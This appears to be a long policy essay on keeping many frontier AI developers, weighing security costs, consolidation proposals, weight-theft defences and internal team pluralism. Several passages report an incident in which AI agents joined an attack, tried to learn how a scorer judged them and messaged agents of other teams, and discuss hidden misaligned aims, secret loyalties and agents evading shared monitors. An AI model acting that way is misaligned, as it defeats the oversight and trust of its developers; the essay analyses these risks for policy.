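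A revenue test would not cover Safe Superintelligence while it sold nothing, whatever it built. Anthropic has proposed a better test, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It applies to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. That would probably cover a rich company without products, but it might still miss a neolab such as Flapping Airplanes. Thresholds based on computing power work worst for the entrants most worth funding, because many of them are trying to need less of it.

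The FRONTIER Act, a House bill whose threshold is also 10²⁶ calculations, would require confidential reports on the risks of models that a developer uses only internally, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. That requirement would matter to a company still years from a launch. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its Democratic sponsor was still rewriting it at the start of December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

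The White House accord of September 2026 covers even fewer companies. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, but it is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, so the accord leaves out two of the seven large American developers and every neolab.

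### The fixed cost of security

Lawmakers have a good reason to exempt small companies. A developer has to pay for guards, isolated networks, staff vetting and outside testers however many customers it has, so these costs usually take up a larger share of a small company's revenue.

| Annual budget | Share spent on a $50 million security bill |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |
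| $1 billion | 5% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $180 million | 28% |

The gap in the table is somewhat too large, because a bigger company has more people and buildings to protect. If the cost were $20 million plus 0.5% of the budget, the $50 billion company would spend 0.54% of its budget and the $500 million company 4.5%. The smaller company's share would be about eight times as large, compared with a hundred times in the table.

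Conditions also reduce the value of the support. A $100 million grant that requires $50 million of extra security is worth $50 million to the developer. A sensible developer would refuse a $40 million grant with the same requirement and keep its existing security. Four years of security at $50 million a year would use up nearly all of the roughly US$210 million that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. A funder that wants secure entrants therefore has to pay for the security on top of the research.

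### Ways to share the bill

A government could run a secure computing site and rent space to several developers. If five tenants split a $50 million bill equally, each would pay $10 million, or 2% of a $500 million budget. Inspectors could also check the site directly. But one break-in or power failure could affect all five tenants, which is the kind of shared failure that diversity is supposed to prevent. Separate buildings and networks would reduce this risk, but they would also reduce the savings.

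The other danger is that the government could use its position as landlord to pressure developers. The 2025 order's terms included a commitment, where appropriate, to supply models to the government for national security work at market rates or better. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a developer that could train only on government machines would find it very hard to refuse the government anything. A lease could limit this pressure by listing the developer's security duties and allowing eviction only for breaking them.

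With shared services, developers would stay in their own buildings. President Trump's June memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. Offering the same help to neolabs would probably cost little, since the agencies already employ the experts. But the Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

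*The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a research consortium like Sematech, which American chip makers formed in 1987 with government money. AI developers would work together on problems they all face, such as making models reliably follow their developers' aims. Small companies would gain the most, because they could not afford the research alone. But if every developer used the same monitoring software, an agent that learned to evade it at one company could evade it at all of them.

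The third remedy is to make requirements stricter as models become more capable, so an entrant pays for strong security only when it has a model worth stealing. The capability of open-weight models is a natural threshold, since a thief gains little from a model weaker than one he can download.

| What the entrant's model can do | Conditions for continued support |
|---|---|
| Less than the best open-weight models | Ordinary computer security; disclosure of the base model |
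| More than any open-weight model at a dangerous skill, such as hacking | Weights kept at an approved site; outside tests before release |
| About as much as the leaders' models | The leaders' own duties, with public money for the fixed part |

A funder could pay in stages and run the tests between payments. This suits neolabs better than a revenue threshold, because a company can become dangerous long before it becomes profitable. One weakness is that a model's abilities can jump during a single training run, so testers would need to examine it partway through. Another is that a government would have to build the approved site years ahead, especially if the site must keep out foreign intelligence services, for entrants that may never qualify.

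### Do the leaders write rules to keep their lead?

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. After Amodei called on the leading developers to agree on "common safety standards" (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), Gomez objected that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of AI safety. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he accepts the risks are real but wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. According to the Greek news site Infocom, he argued in a post that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else.

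Gomez has a stake in this argument, as the leading developers do in theirs. The best reply to him is that the leaders' own proposals mostly exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would not cover a developer with $400 million in revenue and $800 million in research spending, so it is probably not designed to keep newcomers out. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that there was a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

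However, customers can still ask exempt companies for more than the law requires. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* predicts that frontier AI testing will follow the path of SOC 2, a voluntary computer security audit that many corporate buyers came to demand. If that happens, a legally exempt start-up might still have to meet the leaders' standard to sell to a bank. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop such standards, and the three leaders are planning their own standards body. Gomez's charge is therefore weak as a criticism of the proposed laws but fairly strong as a criticism of private standards that a few companies write among themselves.

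Exempting new entrants from the conditions would meet Gomez's objection but leave their model weights poorly guarded, while including them would protect the weights without meeting the objection. Paying the fixed part of entrants' security costs is the only one of these options that addresses both problems, and it would be cheap compared with a training run. Entrants would also need seats on the bodies that write the standards.

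### Do common tests make models more alike?

Frazier argues that heavy regulation can lock in today's model designs, training methods and tests. Regulators tend to judge new risks more harshly than familiar ones, he says, so cautious developers stay with what has already been approved. His evidence comes from the histories of the telegraph and the drug industry, and he has no data on AI models. He concedes that having many frontier developers may make theft and loss of control more likely.

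How much a rule reduces diversity among models depends on what it specifies. A rule about locks and staff vetting has almost no effect on how a model behaves. Requiring a particular method of fine-tuning would make models more alike, and so raise b, the share of failures with a common cause. Required tests have an intermediate effect, because developers adjust their models until they pass.

Suppose several developers' models have picked up the same flaw from shared training text, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If every developer uses the same test, there is a 20% chance that nobody notices the flaw. If developers use tests with unrelated blind spots and warn each other, the chance falls to 4% with two tests and 0.8% with three. Real tests would share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. A fixed common test also gives models a single target to learn, and the agents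 in the Hugging Face incident were trying to work out how a scorer judged them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the September accord names no common auditor or single testing method. That is an advantage for diversity, though it makes the companies' results harder to compare.

Common rules can allow different designs. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Los Angeles Times that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it avoids crashes. Airbus and Boeing must meet much the same safety rules, yet Airbus's flight computers normally stop a pilot from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing's traditionally let the pilot override them. Regulators could accept both because they could test whether each aircraft flew safely. Officials can test an entrant's security in the same way, by hiring people to try to steal its model weights,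 and let the entrant choose its defences. Nobody can yet test reliably for hidden misalignment, so an official who wants assurance about a model's aims will be tempted to prescribe how developers train it.

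## What is the case for putting frontier development in a few tightly secured projects?

Even with strict security, each new developer adds some risk that a model will be stolen or escape. Some people conclude that only one or a few developers should work at the frontier, behind much stronger security than any company has now. This is called consolidation, and it usually involves government protection or control. Its supporters disagree about who should run such a project and what should happen to everyone else.

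### What would become of the other developers?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the leading American companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would pay for the chips and power, and allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join. The companies would return to civilian products once the most dangerous period passed. No such merger had begun by December 2026.

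The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with several leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than merge them, and to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. This would preserve several model lineages, though a newer lab without a contract might wait longer for chips.

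Others want a project that belongs to many countries. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium of states that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. People sometimes call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but CERN has no monopoly on physics and its founding treaty requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that copied CERN would add a model lineage to the existing ones, and its openness would make it poorly suited to protecting model weights from theft.

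Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes a fourth design. One project would pretrain and safety-test the models, and many private companies would fine-tune them and sell access. The models would all share one lineage, although OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident suggests that some dangerous behaviors arise after pretraining, and those might still differ between companies. The companies would probably have to fine-tune on the project's machines, since otherwise the weights would be stored in as many places as before.

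The calls of 2026 to nationalise AI companies mostly concern ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he clarified that he meant seizure without payment, using the Defense Production Act. That law lets a president require companies to fill government orders first, but Congress let the law's powers to requisition property lapse in 1953, and the Constitution requires compensation for property the government takes.

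| Proposal | Who controls it | Other developers | Frontier lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | US government, with allies | The American leaders merge into it | Probably one outside China |
| The commission's programme | Companies, under government contract | Continue | Several |
| Multinational monopoly | Member states | Must stop work on advanced AI | One |
| Shared laboratory like CERN | Member states | Continue | One more than now |
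| Shared pretraining project | A government or regulated body | Fine-tune and sell its models | One |
| Sanders's fund | A public commission holds half the shares | Continue | Unchanged at first |
| Ackerman's seizure | US government | Pass to the state | Unchanged unless the state merges them |

Sanders's bill could reduce diversity without reducing the number of companies. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares in every large AI company, mainly to block harmful decisions. If they pressed every company to adopt the same training method, they would raise b, the share of failures with a common cause. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects for a different reason. He expects the present owners to keep control and the government to acquire a financial interest in the companies it regulates (Boulard, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*).

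### When one failure is enough

If a single escaped or stolen model could cause a catastrophe by itself, the important number is the chance that at least one project fails. For n independent projects that each fail with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each project has an independent 10% chance of failure, a single project fails 10% of the time, while three projects have a 27% chance of at least one failure. For the three together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to cut its risk to about 3.5%.

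The calculation changes if some failures have a common cause, as in the earlier formula for joint failure.

| Projects | Independent failures | 30% of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 22% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 10% |

Shared flaws weaken the arguments both for and against concentrating development in a few projects. If every developer's model has the same defect, adding another developer neither protects against that defect nor increases the danger from it.

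Supporters of consolidation think one failure could well cause a catastrophe, because destroying is easier than protecting. A released virus can infect millions of people before anyone has a vaccine, and another company's sound model may not help them in time. These supporters think a country should train as few dangerous models as possible and examine each one thoroughly before training the next.

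The formula assumes that the single project would be as risky as each of its rivals. It might be safer if it had more time and better security, or more dangerous if it rushed as if in wartime.

### Would one project have more time to test?

A developer that delays a model alone loses ground to its competitors, and the lawsuit that followed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown shows how hard it is for developers to agree to delay together. A single project could delay a model without needing other developers to agree. Aschenbrenner also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI systems start improving themselves. Somebody might then have to decide within days whether to postpone a training run because of ambiguous safety tests, while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the weights.

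How long the project could pause depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals. If China trails the frontier by only a few months, as the best open-weight models do, an American project that stopped for six months would lose its lead. A longer lead would allow a longer pause, but only an agreement that included China could remove the limit.

Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might compete with one another, and a government could still restrain several companies by regulation without a merger. They also point out that rivalry can improve safety, because companies have reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish research that makes them look responsible. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic had done so.

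Their critics doubt that customers will add much to this pressure. People kept using models that had visibly lied to them because those models were also the most capable. A model with hidden aims would presumably behave well in everyday use, so customers could not reward a rival for not having any.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all American chips might reduce the pressure to race, even if it sped up development, because a larger lead would let the United States slow down when it became dangerous to continue. But China could pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also make the merged project slower than the companies it replaced. Some critics would welcome the delay as extra time for safety research, but it would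 help only if nobody less careful overtook the project.

Hadshar and Davidson's best point is that a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically hard to pause just before reaching AGI. The commission's call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI supports this.

### What would it take to stop a state from stealing the weights?

Aschenbrenner thinks espionage alone would justify a government project, because he doubts that any private company could withstand a Chinese intelligence service that made stealing the weights its highest priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and the report concedes that a national project would not be easy to secure.

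Most of the debate uses a scale, from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, that rates a developer by the strongest attacker it could keep out. The report describes 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Security level | Attackers it should keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
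| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised crime groups and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the best state hackers |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

To reach SL5, a developer would have to keep the weights in very few places, on networks cut off from the internet. It would need chips that protect the weights even while the model is running, and would have to check equipment for tampering before installing it. Staff would go through security vetting and work under constant monitoring, and no employee could access the weights alone.

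The developer would also limit how much data can leave the site. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. If the site's only outward connection carried one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take about five and a half years. This limit works well for a research site but badly for a commercial service. A service that sends its customers 500 billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, transmits two terabytes of text daily, and a thief could hide the weights in that traffic much more easily. A project would therefore have to give up one of its strongest defences to sell its best model widely, or else deny other people the model's benefits.

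*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the parts of SL5 that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware orders and trained organisations. A company that discovers its model is dangerous cannot add these within a month. An older assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 might need five years of research and development. The think tank IFP has published a plan for a national sprint to reach SL5.

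These long preparations strengthen the case for consolidation, because a government has limited experts and secure sites and could concentrate them on one project. They also create a problem for Aschenbrenner's schedule. If companies merged in 2027 and the project did not reach SL5 until 2031, one organisation would hold all the best American weights during the project's most important years without yet being able to protect them from a determined state.

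Guarding the weights would also leave the methods exposed. RAND researchers extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient, and found them much harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A merger would bring together staff who know the secrets of every leading company. The original Manhattan Project used military guards, censored mail and restricted what each worker knew, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb.

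Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money, and closer government support. But they expect it to attract heavier and earlier attacks, because the merger would signal to China how much the United States valued the technology. If the project grew very large, it could also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. They conclude that the government could instead provide strong security to several projects or require them to have it.

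Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, since a thief needs only one set of weights. One critic supposes that hackers have a 50% chance against a single project. If they had to divide their effort among three and had a 33% chance against each, they would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Under the same assumptions, three projects would be as secure as the single one only if the hackers' chance against each were about 21%. Each additional project also adds people who could leak secrets or spy.

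The critics' arithmetic is right, but they assume that all three models are equally worth stealing. A thief who steals from a developer a year behind the leader gets a model that is a year behind. One of the two Forethought researchers also replied that the projects only need to be secure enough for the danger they pose, even if a single project would be more secure. The same researcher expected that the US government could bring two to five projects to SL4 and perhaps SL5, but this is a guess, and both researchers say they are not security experts.

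A government could set a security standard rather than guess in advance how many projects to allow. It could forbid training models above some capability except at sites that met the standard, and allow every project that did. The country would keep three model lineages if three projects qualified, though it might end up with only one.

### Who would control the project?

Aschenbrenner also wants a government project because he does not trust company executives with a technology he expects to decide wars. He argues that an unelected chief executive with a much more intelligent AI system might be able to overthrow the government. Elected leaders already control an army that could seize power, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept it from doing so for centuries. He adds that private companies with their own nuclear weapons would not be a sensible check on the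 state.

Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that a chief executive would not need employees' cooperation for a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. This weakens his argument, since an officer's refusal likewise protects the public only while the government needs officers. A president whose AI systems could plan operations, run drones and write propaganda would need far fewer people to agree, so the old safeguards would be much weaker. Congress could set limits on the project, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm its senior officials, but these measures work only if the project still obeys the law after it has become very powerful.

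Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful mainly as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can already order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent, and most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polls. She applies the warning to the heads of AI companies, but it applies equally to a president in charge of the only frontier project.

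Hadshar and Davidson treat concentrated power as the main cost of consolidation. They expect three effects:

- The project would have no competitors with the knowledge and the motive to expose its misconduct.
- People outside would get less access to advanced AI, because the project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with anyone.
- It would work much more closely with the government than any one of several companies would, so two centres of power would become nearly one.

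All three would make it easier for a small group to take and keep control. The pair are particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where hidden training makes a model serve its developers or a small faction. An outside expert with a comparable model might discover such a loyalty. If only the project's own staff could study the model, the conspirators would have to deceive or recruit far fewer people.

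The government could reduce the danger by requiring the project to let many companies sell its models, and by restricting its right to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less reliable than competition, because the government could repeal them, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence for this, because the government could remove the company but could not make it comply. Staff of a single national project who objected to mass surveillance would have no company to speak for them.

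Hadshar and Davidson think that centralising Western development is "probably net bad", mostly because of these risks. They call this very uncertain, but are more confident that nobody should feel sure centralising would be net good. They list several ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure more than one project, regulation might fail to restrain rivals, or China might have too few chips to respond. Misaligned AI might also be so much more likely than humans to seize power that this risk outweighs everything else, though they have not modelled that comparison. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate.

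They also reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but that two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it. The government could also work through contracts, as it does with aircraft makers. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, it could make that company sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would spread power but reduce diversity, since any models that rivals built on those weights would be derived from the leader's.

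R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control altogether and notes that new information technologies have long prompted similar calls for it. Nationalisation could benefit the companies. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI welcome government involvement because it could shift their legal liabilities, such as those for copyright infringement. He offers no proof, and his company sells software to the government.

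### What each side assumes about misalignment

People who want one project usually assume that each new frontier model has a substantial chance of being misaligned, that different developers' models fail independently, and that a misaligned model would do damage before an aligned one could stop it. Hadshar and Davidson assume a lower risk, and they worry more about a misaligned model with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned models. Whether an aligned rival could stop a misaligned model in time matters most for choosing between one project and two.

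Suppose two projects each have an independent 10% chance of producing a misaligned model. There is a 1% chance that both do, which always leads to disaster, and an 18% chance that exactly one does. In the second case, the outcome depends on whether the sound project, or people using its model, can stop the other. If they succeed half the time, the total risk of disaster is 1% + 9% = 10%, the same as with one project. This break-even success rate is one half whatever the risk per project. Causes that make both projects fail together don't change it, because they would have made a single project fail too. With three projects at 10% each, the sound ones would have to prevent disaster about 63% of the time when one or two fail to match the risk of a single project.

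The answer does change if consolidation changes the risk itself.

| Risk of misalignment in the single project | How often the sound rival must succeed for two projects at 10% to be as safe |
|---|---|
| 5% (more time to test) | 78% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 15% (more haste or less scrutiny) | 22% |

Nobody knows how often a sound rival would succeed against a rogue model, and the evidence so far is mixed. A separate developer can study a competitor's public product but rarely sees its internal models, and an internal model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. Goel and colleagues also found that models tend to be lenient when judging models that make similar mistakes. Some models may even join an attack, as GPT-5.6 Sol agents did in that one. Both models came from OpenAI, though, so the attack is weak evidence of how a Google model would respond to a rogue OpenAI one.

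A careful rival could also help by demonstrating publicly that a common training method produces deceptive models, which other developers and regulators could hardly ignore. A single project might make the same discovery, but its leaders could keep it secret. The critics answer that developers who find a solution will treat it as a trade secret, and that the public demonstration might come too late. One of the Forethought researchers has since become more worried about racing and now thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six.

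The likelihood of misalignment still matters because it determines how much risk of a human takeover is worth accepting. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned system, and an aligned rival can never stop one. Moving from two projects to one then lowers the chance of disaster from 19% to 10%, and a government might accept a few percentage points of added takeover risk in return. If each project's risk is 1%, consolidation lowers the chance by at most one point. If aligned rivals succeed 40% of the time, it lowers the chance by 1.8 points at the higher risk and 0.2 points at the lower one, so a small increase in takeover risk would cancel the benefit.

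## Could a single project keep competing teams and models inside it?

Several consolidation plans would leave only one model lineage at the Western frontier. A single project could try to preserve more than one by keeping separate teams and models inside itself, an arrangement called internal pluralism. This might let a country tighten security without losing the second opinion that rival developers provide.

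Suppose a government moves frontier development to one secure site and sets up three teams there. Each team chooses its own training text, pretrains its own base model and writes its own reinforcement-learning tasks. Before any team deploys a model, another team spends several weeks trying to show that the model is unsafe. The testing team gets the model's weights, training records and transcripts, which competing companies almost never show each other.

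The chance that at least one of the three models is misaligned is the same as it would be for three separate companies. The design helps only if the checkers catch a bad model in time.

### What the teams must keep apart

Under the software standard IEEE 1012, checkers should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that this independence is no longer enough when AI models write, defend and test software. Two organisations can meet the standard while using the same model, or models trained on the same text.

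Let b be the chance that a builder creates a flaw in a given task, and t the chance that a checker misses it. Across all tasks, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average, and the covariance (Cov) is positive when builder and checker do badly on the same tasks. If each fails 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. If both fail only on the hardest fifth of tasks, and half the time on those, the figure is 20% × 50% × 50%, or 5%.

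Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that somebody else planted. A checker that misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of planted ones has a ratio of three, and a ratio of one would mean independence. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws, but the contest did not test whether they could find flaws in software that similar AI systems had written.

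A single project could measure the ratio routinely because it would hold every team's models and records. Misalignment would be harder to plant than a software bug, though. Nobody knows whether aims that researchers instil on purpose resemble those that arise by accident.

| What to keep apart | What could go wrong if teams share it |
|---|---|
| Training text and the filters applied to it | The models have the same gaps and errors |
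| Weights and model outputs | One team fine-tunes or distils another's model |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and scorers | The models learn the same ways to cheat |
| Software stores and networks | Agents from different teams exchange messages, as in July 2026 |
| Staff | People who change teams bring their old methods with them |
| Managers and budgets | One person can impose a common recipe or soften a critical report |
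| Rewards for success | Checkers who are paid for fast releases have little reason to find faults |

Some overlap between teams is unavoidable, since they would probably all use the public web. A secure site already limits what each worker may know, which makes it easier to keep the teams' staff and code separate. Checkers need an exception to those limits, and they should write down their own judgement before reading the builders' report. Ghanem notes that a reviewer who sees a machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

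Rewards are harder to get right. Teams that compete for the same chips have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults, while teams that review each other year after year have a reason to go easy. The director could reward teams only for finding faults that a third group can reproduce.

### What it costs to split the chips

If frontier developers quadruple their training compute each year, a model trained on a share s of the project's chips will be about ln(1/s) / ln 4 years behind one trained on all of them.

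| Split of the chips | Delay for the largest team | Delay for the smallest team |
|---|---|---|
| One team | None | None |
| 80 / 20 | 2 months | 14 months |
| 50 / 50 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Three equal teams | 9.5 months | 9.5 months |

These delays are probably overestimated, because developers also use many chips for experiments and serving customers. Even so, an equal split would cancel much of the benefit of merging. If three companies of equal size merge and then form three equal teams, each team has the chips it had before. The project would gain shared security and better checking, but not the longer lead over China that is supposed to give it time for testing.

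An 80/20 split would set the main team back only slightly. The smaller team's model would be about a year behind, which might make it good enough to read another model's records but not to replace that model.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

In the 1980s engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a missile-defence program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests.

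They then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the first faults the researchers traced involved both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it.

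Extra programs could still be useful. No more than eight of the 27 in the experiment failed on any test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that programs fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed the same test in 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

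Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but largely by outvoting a few bad programs. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each on average, mostly because two of the three programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, for example, many programs used the circle through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. Agents from several companies made this mistake.

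Voting did less well in a broader test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the request. On one narrow task, though, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) found that a vote among three models corrected 36 of 37 single failures, because the models failed on different cases.

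These are coding and data errors, and misaligned aims may not follow the same pattern. Still, they suggest that a project should give its teams separately pretrained models, since giving one shared model different instructions would add little. The project should probably also assign the teams different methods, because teams that compete on performance are likely to choose the same ones if left free. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for shared causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. A project director could do the same by forbidding one team to use another's data sources or style of reinforcement learning, though this would reduce performance somewhat.

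### When to run several approaches and when to drop one

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) studied how many competing designs the Air Force should pay for. He found that parallel work makes most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reproduces an example from Nelson's 1961 paper. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. Testing then shows whether the design is good, which has a 40% chance. Finishing a good design takes $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. With n prototypes, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.6ⁿ.

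| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

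Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the buyer from finishing a poor design. Building three is best if a month's delay costs $1 million. Building prototypes one after another is cheapest for a buyer who can wait. In each case the buyer finishes only one design and drops the others after testing.

The Manhattan Project followed similar logic. On May 23, 1942, the committee in charge recommended pursuing all four methods of making bomb material because it could not tell which would work best, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010*. One team's centrifuges kept breaking from vibration, and the project cancelled them on November 12. It took the other three methods straight to full-sized plants. By the end of the war, the project had spent about $2.2 billion.

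At Oak Ridge, rival methods of separating uranium became stages of a single process. Uranium passed from one plant to the next, each using a different method, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*. The project dropped the centrifuge, which later became the preferred method of poorer countries, Scherer notes. Dropping it was sensible given the wartime deadline, but the decision was based on that deadline rather than the method's long-term promise.

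The Manhattan Project shows how valuable a small side project can be. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* says that the first plan was for two gun-type bombs, one uranium and one plutonium, which would fire one piece of the material into another. A few researchers worked at low priority on implosion, which squeezes the material with explosives. In July 1944 the laboratory found that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early in a gun, and it abandoned the plutonium gun on the 17th, according to the Department of Energy. The laboratory then reorganised around implosion, and the United States dropped an implosion bomb on Nagasaki thirteen months later.

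A project developing AI could use Nelson's approach to choose training methods, since small trial runs are cheap compared with a frontier run. But his approach ends with one design, and a project guarding against shared flaws has to keep paying for a second model after the first has won. According to RAND's summary of Nelson's work, parallel paths suit projects whose early stages can greatly reduce uncertainty. An early test can show that a model is weak, but it may reveal nothing about hidden aims. The economics of parallel research therefore offers clearer support for starting several teams than for keeping them.

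### Two nuclear laboratories and Team B

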